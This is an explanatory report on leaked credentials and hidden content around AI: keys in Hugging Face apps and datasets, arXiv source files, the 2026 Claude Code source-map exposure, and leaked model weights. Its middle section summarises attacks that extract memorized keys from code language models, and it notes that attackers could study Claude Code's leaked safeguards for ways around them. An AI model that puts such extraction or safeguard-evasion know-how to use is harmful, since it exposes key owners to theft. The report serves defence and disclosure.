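In Gu and colleagues' study, 132,853 Hugging Face apps had their keys stored on the settings page, as Hugging Face advises. This protects a key from accidental publication with the code, but not from a break-in. In 2024 an intruder got into the system that runs the demo apps and may have read some of the stored secrets. Hugging Face revoked the tokens among them and told the affected users.

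A running app can also expose a key. The app has to read the key to use it, and if the developer has set it to print its settings for debugging, the key ends up in the app's log. Hugging Face showed the button for opening this log only to the app's developers, who could reasonably assume that nobody else could read it. Gu and colleagues found that any Hugging Face user could read the log of any public app. By the time they wrote their paper, Hugging Face had fixed several of the other problems they reported, but not this one.

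The paper's introduction lists "936 credential leaks despite following official guidelines" among its findings. This is the number of apps that the researchers' software flagged because their code seemed to send a secret to the log. The researchers then checked a random sample of 500 by hand and confirmed leaks in 94, or 18.8%. If the same share holds for all the flagged apps, the number of real cases is

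936 × 94/500 ≈ 176

Allowing for sampling error, the number is probably between about 155 and 200, or roughly one in every 750 Hugging Face apps that use stored secrets.

Many of the false alarms were apps that printed only part of a key, such as its first five characters. Others printed the whole key, but only when a request to the outside service failed. The researchers did not count these as leaks, although a failed request could still put the key in the log. Some of the confirmed cases may be fairly harmless. A Microsoft demo, for example, printed a stored value called AZURE_ENDPOINT, which, judging by its name, is the web address of a service and not a password. Another app printed its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives to a language model.

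The software also missed some leaks. The researchers checked 100 apps that it had not flagged and found two that printed secrets. They consider this a low rate, but about 30,000 unflagged apps used secrets and wrote to a log. If 2% of those leaked, the software missed about 600 cases, more than three times the 176 it found. The true number is probably lower, because the researchers picked the 100 from a group they thought especially risky. Two cases are also too few for a good estimate, but there may be many more leaks on the site than the software found.

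ModelScope lets only an app's administrators read these logs. On Replicate, outsiders need a long random identifier to read a log, and Gu and colleagues confirmed no leaks in the 3,772 apps whose logs were available. Hugging Face blanks out its own tokens in logs but not keys for other services. The researchers recommend that platforms keep logs private and blank out every stored secret, as GitHub's job service does. Either change would protect developers who don't know that their app prints a key.

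Visitors' keys can end up in the logs too. Some demo apps ask visitors to supply their own key for a paid language model, so that the developer doesn't have to pay for their requests. The software flagged 9,372 apps that seemed to log what visitors typed. Judging by the names and labels of the input boxes, 138 of these apps recorded credentials such as OpenAI keys, and 62 recorded medical information. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this group, but most of the apps flagged for logging developers' secrets were false alarms. When an app does log a visitor's key, its page shows her no button for opening the log, so she may never learn that she needs to replace the key.

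## Secrets carried and multiplied by public datasets

A key in a notebook or an old commit can end up in datasets its owner has never heard of. Programs called crawlers collect public web pages and code in bulk, and researchers turn the results into training data for language models, sometimes with the keys still in it.

### How one key reaches many datasets

Suppose a developer leaves an Amazon cloud key in a script and uploads the script to a public GitHub repository. A crawler then copies the script into a *corpus*, a large collection of text for training models. If the developer removes the key from her script the next day, the corpus will still contain it. One such corpus, The Stack, consists of public source code. Its third version covers 224 million repositories, and the crawl for it ended on 7 August 2025, according to Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials.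 Nobody Revoked Them* (2026).

Other researchers build on the corpus. One team might keep only the Python files, while another mixes the code with web pages. Many teams remove duplicates, but this leaves one copy of each file, so the key stays in the dataset unless somebody filters for keys. Ayrey found two near-identical copies of stack-edu, a dataset derived from The Stack, that shared all 19,977 of their live keys. Keys from The Stack also ended up in Dolma 3, a training dataset from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the data behind its models.

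Keys on web pages usually reach datasets through Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. Some keys are already on many pages before they are crawled. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that one key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Leon also noticed that some software firms use the same key on several clients' websites.

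### Keys from conversations with chatbots

People also paste keys into chatbots when they ask for help with code. The Infura key that spread to 1,131 datasets came from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024.

In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for other keys in the 82,843 WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT had written code. They searched for words such as "SECRET" and found 1,380 conversations. Many contained only placeholders that ChatGPT had written for the user to fill in, so the researchers trained a small classifier to discard these, which left 209. They read all 209 and found real secrets in 111. Users had supplied the secret in 84 of these, but some had pasted the same one several times, so there were only 34 different keys. The researchers did not publish a list of the keys because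 some were still in use.

That is about one coding conversation in a thousand. The true rate may be higher, because the search would miss a key without a telltale word nearby, and the classifier was trained on made-up examples. The keys evidently remained in WildChat despite its anonymization.

Even a rare leak of this kind can be copied many times. Ayrey found a working Amazon key linked to a Brazilian lending company in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations, and in about 18 copies of the dataset. Somebody had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, so the company could have searched all its own repositories without finding the leak.

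### The scan of Hugging Face's datasets

Ayrey's team downloaded every public dataset repository on the hub, including all branches and large files. The team converted tables, archives and other formats into plain text and ran TruffleHog, the company's scanner for secrets, on it. The scan covered 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files, and the team counted only keys that providers still accepted.

The team found 221,303 different live secrets in 6,003 datasets, or 0.7% of the roughly 815,000 datasets on the hub and 0.9% of the 670,000 whose scans finished without errors. The affected datasets included some of the best-known training corpora. The Stack and its copies contained 51,571 of the secrets, nearly a quarter of the total. Ai2's Dolma datasets contained 28,110, some of which were also in The Stack or its copies.

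About 44% of the secrets were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in ten or more. Almost all of those 19,380 (99.3%) had passed through one of the large scraped corpora. The makers of these few corpora could prevent most of the wide copying by filtering out keys before publishing, but they couldn't do anything about the copies that already exist.

Ai2 appears in these results partly because it is unusually open. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data private, so outsiders can't count the keys in it. Their data may well contain many of the same keys.

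Truffle Security sells secret scanning, so it benefits from reporting large numbers. Ayrey withheld the keys, the file locations and most of the names of affected datasets and owners, which protects the owners but prevents outsiders from checking his individual findings. Others could repeat the scan, because the datasets are public and TruffleHog is open source. It would be expensive, though Ayrey implies that his team spent less than $200,000. The best independent support so far comes from Khanmohammadi and colleagues, who found working keys in WildChat. Their finding confirms that the problem exists but not how large it is.

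His most dramatic finding, the 393 gigabytes of personal information, is the hardest to check because he left the details for a later post. He estimates that the data covers 3.7% of the world's population, which is about 300 million people, or 1.3 kilobytes each. That would be enough for a name, an address and a few other details, so the two figures are at least consistent.

### Earlier and later scans by the same company

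Truffle Security's first large scan of training data, in early 2025, covered Common Crawl's archive for December 2024. Leon reported 11,908 live secrets in 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion web pages. About one page in a thousand contained a live secret, and 63% of the secrets were on more than one page. The most common type was a key for Mailchimp, an email marketing service. Developers had put nearly 1,500 of these keys in website code that runs in the visitor's browser, where anyone can read them, when they should have kept them on the server.

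The title of Leon's post attributes these keys to the training data of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, but Leon did not have access to that data. He reasoned that DeepSeek trains on Common Crawl. Developers usually filter Common Crawl heavily before training on it, so many pages with keys may never have reached DeepSeek's models.

The Hugging Face scan covered nineteen times as much data and found nearly nineteen times as many secrets. The similar rate of secrets per terabyte is probably a coincidence, because the hub also holds images, audio and many copies of the same text, so a terabyte there is not comparable with a terabyte of web pages.

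In September 2026 Truffle Security reported finding 543,699 secrets in The Stack v3 that still worked in July 2026, almost a year after the crawl ended. Half had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. The team counted only secrets that still worked, so the claim in the post's title that nobody revoked them is true by construction, and the count can't be used to estimate what share of leaked secrets owners revoke. The count also leaves out secrets that existed only in a repository's history, because the dataset contains just the latest version of each repository's main branch.

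### Publishers' own keys and strangers' keys

The scan of the hub found 787 live Hugging Face tokens, and Ayrey's team traced most of them to their owners. In 63 cases, the owner had published the token in their own dataset. About 700 tokens belonged to people whose text had ended up in someone else's dataset.

People who leaked their own token had typically left it in a notebook, a cache file or a backup that they uploaded by accident. It was often the token they used for the upload. The head of product at an AI infrastructure startup had left a token in the company's benchmark dataset that gave permission to change files across the account. An administrator of several organizations that publish training data had made a similar mistake, as had researchers at two AI labs.

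These leaks are relatively easy to fix because the publisher owns the token, receives Hugging Face's warning email and can revoke the token immediately. If an Enterprise customer's Hugging Face token appears in a public repository, Hugging Face revokes it automatically. Checking the files before upload would also have caught many of these tokens.

When the key belongs to a stranger, the publisher can't revoke it and may not be able to tell whose it is, and the owner probably doesn't know the dataset exists. All the cloud and database keys that Ayrey's team could trace belonged to strangers. In these cases the provider is best placed to act, because it can identify the account from the key and disable any number of keys at once.

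After the Common Crawl scan, Leon's team gave up on contacting some 12,000 website owners, many of whom would not have known what a secret was. It instead contacted the providers with the most affected customers, and those providers revoked or replaced several thousand keys. But a provider that revokes a key without asking the customer may break a program that still depends on it.

Revoking the Infura key at the provider would disable every copy of it. Ayrey writes that revoking the key at its source would do nothing about the other 1,130 copies, but that is true of deleting it from WildChat.

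### What the keys opened

Ayrey gives details for the following groups of keys.

| Service | Live keys | What the keys gave access to |
|---|---|---|
| AI services such as OpenAI and Gemini | 11,496 | Use of paid models at the owner's expense |
| Hosted databases | 8,594 | 3.5 terabytes of data in total |
| Google Cloud | 8,557 | 3,811 projects, some of which seemed to be for healthcare or payments |
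| Mailgun (email) and Slack (workplace chat) | 5,885 | Sending email from the owner's domain, and company chat workspaces |
| Amazon's cloud | 3,343 | At least 185 terabytes of storage, including 51.7 terabytes closed to the public |
| Hugging Face | 787 | 237 could change files and 70 could administer an organization |
| GitHub | 349 | 223 could change code in any repository the owner could |
| Docker Hub, a site for sharing container images | 318 | Uploading new versions of the owner's images |

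These groups add up to about 39,000 keys, less than a fifth of the total. Ayrey writes little about what the rest opened.

Many of the databases seemed to be for tutorials, and only 89 of the MongoDB clusters held more than a gigabyte. The largest held more than a sixth of all the data behind the database logins. A few of the others look serious, including a database tied to a US defense contractor and several tied to a Brazilian federal agency. The team never looked inside, so it couldn't say whether the contents were sensitive. When it tried the 6,802 MongoDB logins again to measure the databases, about one in ten no longer connected.

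Ayrey estimates that thieves could run up at least $920,000 a year in charges on the keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. He multiplies 768 live keys by $100 a month, the default spending limit for new paying customers. He calls the result a floor because some accounts have much higher limits. But the true figure could also be lower, because a spending limit is the most an account can be charged, some of these accounts may have no working payment method, and the owners would have to overlook the charges for a whole year.

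The GitHub tokens are more worrying, although there are far fewer of them. A stranger with one of these could add malicious code to a program, and everyone who installed the next version would receive it. One token belonged to the founder of a widely used registry for the Model Context Protocol. The founder's account was connected to the protocol's official organization, whose repositories have more than 178,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Ayrey doesn't say whether anyone could use this token to change the official repositories, which would depend on the founder's permissions there. The team also looked for tokens for npm and PyPI, the main sites from which developers install JavaScript and Python packages, and found none that worked.

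The Amazon keys may also be more dangerous than the amount of storage suggests. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* describes an August 2026 retest of 10,616 keys that had leaked in public places, including Hugging Face datasets. Of these, 88% still worked, and 768, about one in twelve of the working keys, gave full control of a company's account. The proportion may be different among keys from datasets alone.

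### Whether trained models reproduce working keys

Language models can memorize strings from their training data and produce them later, so a leaked key might reach people who never see the dataset. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a test for this. The researchers planted random strings, called canaries, in a model's training text, then compared how well the model predicted them with how well it predicted similar strings it had never seen. Models memorized even rare strings, and did so early in training.

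Real keys are harder to study, because a model can also invent a string in the right format. Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025) ran the best experiment on ordinary use, described in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*. They tested two versions of OLMo, a fairly small Ai2 model, each trained on a different version of Dolma, and could compare the models' answers with the training data. Given ordinary programming and mathematics tasks, the models occasionally produced an email address or phone number from the training data, but never a secret key.

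Rabin and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew part of the training data. They took code from Dolma, removed a key, email address or phone number, and asked an older and a newer model to fill in what was missing. With ten attempts per prompt, the newer model produced the right string for 2.41% of prompts. Its training data had 65% fewer code files with secret keys than the older model's, yet it reproduced keys more often with the most effective type of prompt. The difference may be due to chance, since only a few dozen of the thousands of trials succeeded. Still, it suggests that a developer who cleans a dataset should also test the model trained on it.

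Models that specialize in code produced more secrets in a test by Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), described in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*. The researchers gave five open models the code leading up to a secret in each of 1,200 public files and had them complete it. The models produced 1,076 real secrets in 6,000 attempts, or 18%. This total may include expired keys, because the researchers counted a secret as real if its provider accepted it or if they could find it on GitHub. It may also count the same secret more than once, because it combines results from all five models. The most common type was a test key for the payment company Stripe, which developers use to try out payments without moving money.

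Commercial code-writing tools can produce keys too. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) tested this by hiding the line of code that contained a secret and having the tools fill it in. Nie and colleagues report that GitHub's Copilot produced 2,702 keys and Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 129. These counts don't show how many of the keys worked.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent experiment, described in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*. They trained three open models on code containing keys they had created themselves, then tried to recover the keys using only the models' answers. Their best method recovered an average of 35% to 49% of the keys, depending on the model, while asking for the most likely completion recovered 28% to 44%. These rates are probably much higher than for a typical leaked key, because the models had just been trained briefly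 on code in which every example contained a key.

Zhao and colleagues also tried their method on three released models. They show six keys that they obtained, three from Qwen3-27B, two from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from GPT-Codex 5.3, and they found all six on GitHub. For ethical reasons, they did not test whether any of the keys worked. The examples suggest that commercial models have memorized some leaked keys, but do not show how often this happens.

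Copying between datasets may increase the risk that a model memorizes a secret. Nie and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models memorize more when the training data repeats a string, and that larger models memorize more than smaller ones. A developer who combines several derivative datasets without removing duplicates across them could train a model on the same key many times.

Language models read text in *tokens*, chunks that are often several characters long. According to *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs*, keys that look highly random character by character but much less random as a sequence of tokens are among the easiest for code models to memorize.

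Models can reproduce leaked keys, at least when given the right context, but there is little evidence that they produce many working ones. A thief who wants working keys would currently do better to search the public datasets, where each key is stored exactly and takes almost no effort to test. Models are a more serious concern when their training data includes private code or conversations that a thief could not otherwise search.

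### Private repositories and personal files

When Ayrey gave a talk about the scan, his team had covered about a quarter of the hub. According to a short summary by it4sec in *Hugging Face security analysis*, the team had by then found about 1,800 private company repositories in the datasets and some 70,000 live secrets. The summary doesn't explain how the team knew the repositories were private or how the repositories ended up in the datasets.

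Some secrets in public datasets may come from repositories that were public when a crawler copied them but are now private. A company that publishes a repository by mistake can make it private again within the hour, but any copy in a dataset remains. Search engines can also keep copies. Lasso Security found 20,580 GitHub repositories that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot could still retrieve after their owners had made them private, because Microsoft's search engine Bing had kept copies. They belonged to 16,290 organizations, including Microsoft and Google, and exposed more than 300 secrets, according to Kowatek's *12,000+ API Keys and Passwords Found in Public Datasets*. Copies of a public dataset are harder to remove than a search engine's, because they may be on thousands of computers rather than under one company's control.

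Conference Intel's *Follow the data to learn the secret*, another summary of Ayrey's talk, reports that the datasets also include personal information but gives no count. This information is harder to contain than the 393 gigabytes in the main scan, which were in private storage that the owner could close by revoking a secret.

People who assemble a dataset can also accidentally publish a key in an image file. it4sec reports that the team found API keys in the metadata of PNG images, the descriptive information stored alongside the picture. The images came from ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program that can save the full instructions for making an image inside the image file. These instructions sometimes included the key for an outside service, which someone viewing the image would not see.

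## Hidden content in paper sources, model cards and software packages

Papers and software packages, like ComfyUI images, can contain more than people see. Researchers check the PDF or run the program, but the files they publish also contain material that appears in neither.

A well-known example is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers about their experiments with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A reader downloaded the LaTeX source from arXiv and found passages about toxic output and intellectual property that the researchers had commented out instead of deleting. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) discuss the case in *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv* and also found 206 files in the source that the paper did not need.

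### Why arXiv publishes the source

Authors who write in LaTeX can't avoid the problem by uploading only the PDF, because arXiv's *Submission Guidelines* don't allow PDFs made from LaTeX. As a result, about 93% of papers on the site come with source files. arXiv's *Why Submit the TeX/LaTeX Source?* justifies the policy by citing accessibility and future formats. It adds that the source records which number belongs to which equation or reference, which makes clickable links possible, and that readers can learn from other authors' LaTeX code.

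Co-authors often write in a shared online editor such as Overleaf, then upload the whole project to arXiv, including any old drafts, unused figures, replies to reviewers and notes to each other. arXiv's *TeX Submissions* asks authors to remove everything the paper doesn't need, but arXiv publishes most of what they leave in.

arXiv does delete some by-products of LaTeX, as well as hidden files and folders, whose names start with a period. This should catch .env files and the .git folder in which Git keeps a project's history. Yet Pennekamp and colleagues found 74 submissions with a complete Git repository. These may date from before arXiv introduced the rule, or the deletion may not always work.

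In *X-raying the arXiv*, Apruzzese and Fass (2026) examined 600,000 submissions from the first four months of each year from 2015 to 2025 and found that 27% of the data was unnecessary for producing the PDF. The share rose from 14% in 2015–2017 to more than 30% after 2020. Most of the unnecessary data only wastes storage, but they also found theses under embargo, links to code repositories that the papers did not mention, and details of experiments that could reveal ongoing research.

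### Passwords and keys in paper sources

Pennekamp and colleagues ran the largest study, which covered all 2.7 million arXiv submissions with source files up to the end of 2025. Their software followed the file references from each paper's main file to identify files the paper didn't use, and it also extracted comments and metadata. The researchers ignored anything that appeared in more than two submissions, to exclude templates and other standard material.

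Some hidden material remained in 88% of the submissions. This figure is a poor measure of harm because it includes harmless comments and the dates on which authors last changed their files. To find secrets, the researchers searched all text files for strings formatted like keys or passwords, then checked samples of the results by hand.

One paper reports 265 API tokens in 128 submissions and four private keys in four others. The tokens included 18 OpenAI keys and five Hugging Face keys. About three-quarters of the tokens were in files the submissions needed, so deleting unused files would not have removed them.

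The number of passwords is less clear. The paper's text reports 171 passwords in 82 submissions after manual checks, but its detailed results list the same two numbers for unchecked matches of one type, passwords inside web addresses. Only an estimated 52 to 73 of these matches were real. The detailed results also list about 2,500 possible passwords of other types, of which an estimated 456 to 632 were real. The total is therefore probably about 500 to 700, or one password for every 3,800 to 5,300 submissions.

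Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025), in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, studied a random sample of 100,000 submissions. They searched for strings in known formats, then used a language model, Qwen-2.5 72B, to scan 6.6 million comments. A language model can recognize a password in an ordinary sentence, such as a note telling a co-author how to log in to a shared account. The model found 47 login details, including those for a Gmail account, a GitHub account and a conference's submission system. The researchers checked all 47 by hand.

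That is about one for every 2,100 papers, roughly twice the rate that Pennekamp and colleagues' results suggest. The difference may be partly due to chance, but it may also be that many authors write passwords in ways that a search for fixed formats misses. Neither team tried to log in with anything it found, so nobody knows how many of these secrets worked.

Dubniczky and colleagues' finding that 9.9% of papers contained a sensitive disclosure is much less reliable. Most of these papers had only personal details or remarks about reviewers and co-authors, and the researchers checked only about a tenth of such findings and don't say how many were wrong. Pennekamp and colleagues used a version of the same model, which flagged 7.0% of comments as sensitive. After labelling 500 comments by hand, they could say only that at least 3.6% were sensitive.

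Dubniczky and colleagues spent about $90 on downloading the papers and running the model. They estimate that searching all of arXiv would cost around $3,300, which a thief could easily afford.

### Links to private documents

Paper sources expose many more private documents than passwords. Authors often share a working document through a link that anyone can use to read or edit it, then leave the link in a comment for their co-authors. Anyone who downloads the source then has that link too.

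Dubniczky and colleagues found nearly 650 links to files and folders on services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. They describe all of these as giving access to private files, but say that only about two-thirds of the content opened without a login, which would be around 430 links. Not all of it was sensitive, and their summary of serious findings lists only 129 private documents and folders. It also lists 28 cases of private model weights or training data, found in links or in the source files. Comments in a paper can evidently expose models as well as passwords, though the researchers give no details of these models and the weights may have been of little value.

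Pennekamp and colleagues found 1,119 links to Google Docs that let anyone view the document and 699 that let anyone edit it. At least 200 exposed sensitive content, such as peer reviews, meeting minutes and, in one case, links to video call recordings. In 18 cases, the researchers could access data about survey participants. Some documents linked to further documents, so one forgotten comment could expose several files that did not appear in the paper's source.

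Apruzzese and Fass independently found at least 200 open Google documents with confidential content. The two studies cover many of the same papers, so their counts probably overlap, but they support each other on the scale of the problem.

Pennekamp and colleagues tested whether anyone was already collecting such links by planting some in a computer science paper that they submitted in May 2025. Visitors followed the links that appeared in the PDF, but by the time the researchers wrote up their results, nobody had followed those that were only in the source. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only one paper and could not detect someone who copied keys from sources without opening links.

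### Why authors miss it, and why a new version doesn't help

Computer science papers contained more hidden material than papers in other fields, and computer security papers contained even more. Pennekamp and colleagues suggest that researchers in these fields have more elaborate source files but aren't more careful with them. General security knowledge doesn't seem to help authors who don't realize their source is public.

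The researchers found credentials or Google Docs links in 1,141 papers and wrote to 2,660 authors. Of the 112 who completed a survey, 41% said they had already known that the source was available and what this meant. The figure may be higher among authors in general, since the researchers contacted only people who seemed to have leaked something.

Uploading a cleaned version of a paper does not remove a leak, because the old source stays public. Apruzzese and Fass wrongly told affected authors that a new version would overwrite the old source, and they repeat the claim in their paper. Pennekamp and colleagues collected the sources of several versions for each of 1.1 million papers, and anyone can still download them. In reply to their warning, seven authors said they had uploaded a clean version, apparently unaware that the old one was still public.

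An author can ask arXiv to take down the source, although arXiv doesn't document this option. Copies would remain in the Internet Archive and in the bulk collection that arXiv provides for researchers. The effective remedies are to revoke an exposed key or restrict access to a linked document.

### Location data and keys in images

Images in a paper's source can contain metadata too. Many social media sites remove this metadata from uploaded photos, but arXiv does not. Pennekamp and colleagues found GPS coordinates in 7,326 submissions. In 235, the coordinates pointed to several places within commuting distance of each other. In nine of the ten the researchers looked at, the places included both a research building and a residential area, so the photos may have revealed where an author lived.

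Neither team reports finding keys in image metadata, but Pennekamp and colleagues searched for keys only in text files. That search would have missed keys like the ones Ayrey's team found in ComfyUI images on Hugging Face. A researcher who illustrates a paper with a ComfyUI image could publish a key in the same way, with no sign of it in the PDF or the LaTeX code.

### How well cleaning tools work

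The simplest way to clean a LaTeX file is to delete everything after a percent sign, which marks a comment. The one-line command on arXiv's website does roughly this. But a percent sign inside a code example is part of the text, and deleting what follows changes the paper. A tool that only searches for percent signs also misses text hidden in other ways, such as after the command that ends the document or inside a condition that is never true.

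The best-known tool is Google's arxiv_latex_cleaner, which arXiv also mentions. It removes comments and unused files, but finds both by searching for patterns in the text. When Pennekamp and colleagues ran it on 2.32 million papers, it kept unneeded files or removed needed ones in half of the papers. Pattern searches of the comments it left behind produced 362 matches, including seven links to Overleaf projects.

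The researchers wrote a replacement, ALC-NG. It builds the paper, records which files LaTeX opens, and discards the rest. It then parses the LaTeX code to tell comments from visible text, and strips the metadata from images and other files. None of the older tools in the study removes metadata.

The researchers tested each tool on small LaTeX examples containing different kinds of hidden text. Only ALC-NG passed all the tests. They also ran the tools on the 2.32 million papers:

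| Tool | Papers from which it removed something and that still compiled | Papers that it damaged or could not process |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv's one-line command | 95% | 4.2% |
| arxiv_latex_cleaner | 91% | 19% |
| arXiv Cleaner | 80% | 80% |
| ALC-NG | 98% | 15% |

The one-line command scores well in the first column because nearly every paper contains a simple comment that it can delete, so a high score there doesn't mean that a tool cleans thoroughly. The columns can add up to more than 100% because a paper may still compile but look different after cleaning.

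ALC-NG therefore cleans best, but it still fails on about one paper in seven, so authors have to compare the cleaned PDF with the original before they submit. That is much easier than looking for comments by hand, and a broken page is visible, unlike a missed password. But Pennekamp and colleagues both developed ALC-NG and designed the tests, so an independent comparison would be useful.

So far, the quality of the tools has mattered less than how few authors use them. Of the papers in the test, 94% still had ordinary comments that even the one-line command would have removed. Dubniczky and colleagues found that several large companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, accounted for a disproportionate share of the papers without comments, which suggests that they have rules or software for cleaning papers before release.

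Since April 2025, arXiv has prompted authors to remove unused files, but only those in the top folder of a submission. Pennekamp and colleagues saw no clear change in the following months.

### The Claude Code release of March 2026

Software packages can hide material in the same way. Anthropic distributes Claude Code, its tool for writing software with Claude models, through npm. The tool's developers write the code in TypeScript, and a program then converts it into compact JavaScript with short, meaningless names and no comments. Users can run this version easily but would struggle to read it.

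Developers trace errors in the compact version with a *source map*, a file that links each part of that version to the original code. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with its source map. Outsiders used this file to obtain about 512,000 lines of original code in some 1,900 files. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the exposure the same day and posted about it on X.

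Accounts differ on how the file exposed the code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* and InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* report that it pointed to a zip archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. The security company Trend Micro, whose technical account is the most precise, says the code was in the file itself, in a field called *sourcesContent*. It also mentions a publicly accessible storage bucket with corresponding files.

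Trend Micro is probably right that the map contained the code itself. The map was 59.8 megabytes, large enough to hold half a million lines of code, and NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* also reports that people could reconstruct 1,906 files from it. The archive may well have existed too, which would explain the other reports. Anthropic could have stopped further downloads by closing the bucket if the map had only pointed to an archive, but with the code in the map, everyone who had downloaded the package already had a copy.

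Anthropic called the exposure "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and nothing in the reports suggests a break-in. The error itself is less clear. InfoQ notes that Bun, the software Anthropic uses to build Claude Code, creates source maps by default. But Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Bun was not the cause, according to *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source*, a post on a developer's blog.

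Several outside accounts blame a missing line in *.npmignore*, a file in which developers list what npm should leave out of a package. Anthropic has not confirmed this in the statements that news outlets quote. With an exclusion list, any file that developers forget to name becomes public, whereas a list of approved files would leave it out. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper about checking AI-generated code before release, adds that exclusion lists go out of date. A project may start producing a new type of file after the list is written. Users would be unlikely to notice an included source map, because it doesn't affect how the program runs.

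In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, said that somebody seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If the safeguards were followed, they evidently did not include an effective check of the package's contents. Anthropic already knew that such a leak could happen, because it had exposed Claude Code's source in February 2025 and withdrawn that version.

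### What the Claude Code source revealed

The exposure did not include the weights of any Claude model. Anthropic said it included no sensitive customer data or credentials either. *VibeGuard* reports that the source contained addresses of internal databases. These addresses are compatible with Anthropic's statement, because an address alone doesn't grant access, but they could help an attacker decide where to look.

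The code did reveal how Claude Code gives the model instructions, lets it use about 40 tools, asks for permission and coordinates several copies working at once. Competitors could learn from this, and attackers could study the safeguards for ways around them. The source also contained finished but unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is away.

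Some developers thought the reaction was exaggerated because the compact JavaScript had always been public, and anyone could read many of Claude Code's instructions to the model in it. That is a fair point about the instructions, but the exposure also gave everyone the original names, comments and file structure, which make the code far easier to understand.

Copies of the code appeared on GitHub within hours. Anthropic withdrew the package and sent takedown notices for the copies, which numbered more than 8,100 according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. By then, developers had begun rewriting the program in other languages, and a notice against the original code may not apply to a rewrite.

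### Model cards that appear early

Developers may upload a model card to a public address before they announce the model, so that the link works on launch day. Anyone who finds or guesses the address can read the card early. In November 2025, the card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro reportedly went online this way shortly before the announcement.

A model card that becomes public early can confirm a model's name and show its test results, its known weaknesses and the developer's assessment of its risks. Competitors might adjust their own announcements. The harm usually fades once the developer announces the model. The harm would be greater if the card were an unfinished draft with incorrect results, or if the developer had not yet decided to release the model.

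The clearest cases from 2026 involve other kinds of documents, including Anthropic's leaked draft announcement of Claude Mythos. Five days after that leak, the Claude Code source gave further evidence of the same model under another internal name, Capybara. Axios reported that the source also contained internal data on how Anthropic's models performed. Even if Anthropic had kept every model card private until launch, a software update could still have exposed some of the same information.

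## Model weights that became public without the developer's decision

The draft announcement of Claude Mythos and the Claude Code source gave outsiders information about Anthropic's models, but no weights. News reports use "leak" for cases like these, for model names that appear early in a catalogue, and for weights that anyone can download. The well-known cases that involve weights had different causes, and most were not accidents.

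### LLaMA, miqu, WizardLM-2 and gpt-oss

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion *parameters*, the numbers that make up the weights. The release was gated, meaning that researchers had to apply for the weights and Meta approved them case by case for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people who download a file also pass it on to others. Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process. The files probably came from an approved applicant, which would make this a deliberate leak, but nobody has publicly identified the person.

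Mistral, a French competitor of Meta, also had a model leaked by someone it had trusted. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only as a paid service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older Mistral model. He suggested on the model's page that the uploader credit Mistral, and did not demand the model's removal.

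Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and withdrew them about a day later, saying that they had forgotten a test for toxic output that Microsoft requires before a release. Other people had already downloaded the weights and soon put them back online. The release was premature but deliberate, so it was not an accidental exposure.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models became partly public a few days before their launch on 5 August 2025, when users noticed pages for them on Hugging Face. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) includes an example in which a user tells the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that details about it have leaked and asks it to find how many *experts* it has. Experts are parts of a model that specialize during training, and the model uses only a few of them for each piece of text. After more than 27 web searches and page visits, the model found an article that correctly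 gave 36 layers and 128 experts per layer, with 4 active at a time.

The example is consistent with an exposure of only names and settings, which a model's configuration file contains. OpenAI did not mention any early exposure of the weights in its announcement. That doesn't rule one out, but it would have mattered little because OpenAI had already decided to release the weights publicly.

Model names that appeared before an announcement have caused similar excitement in 2026. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026), reports that an entry for an unannounced model called Claude Fable 5.5 appeared in a catalogue for Microsoft's cloud on 13 October and vanished a day later. Requests to the model then returned an error. Even if the entry was genuine, it revealed only a name and did not give outsiders a model they could run.

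### What the holder of the weights can do

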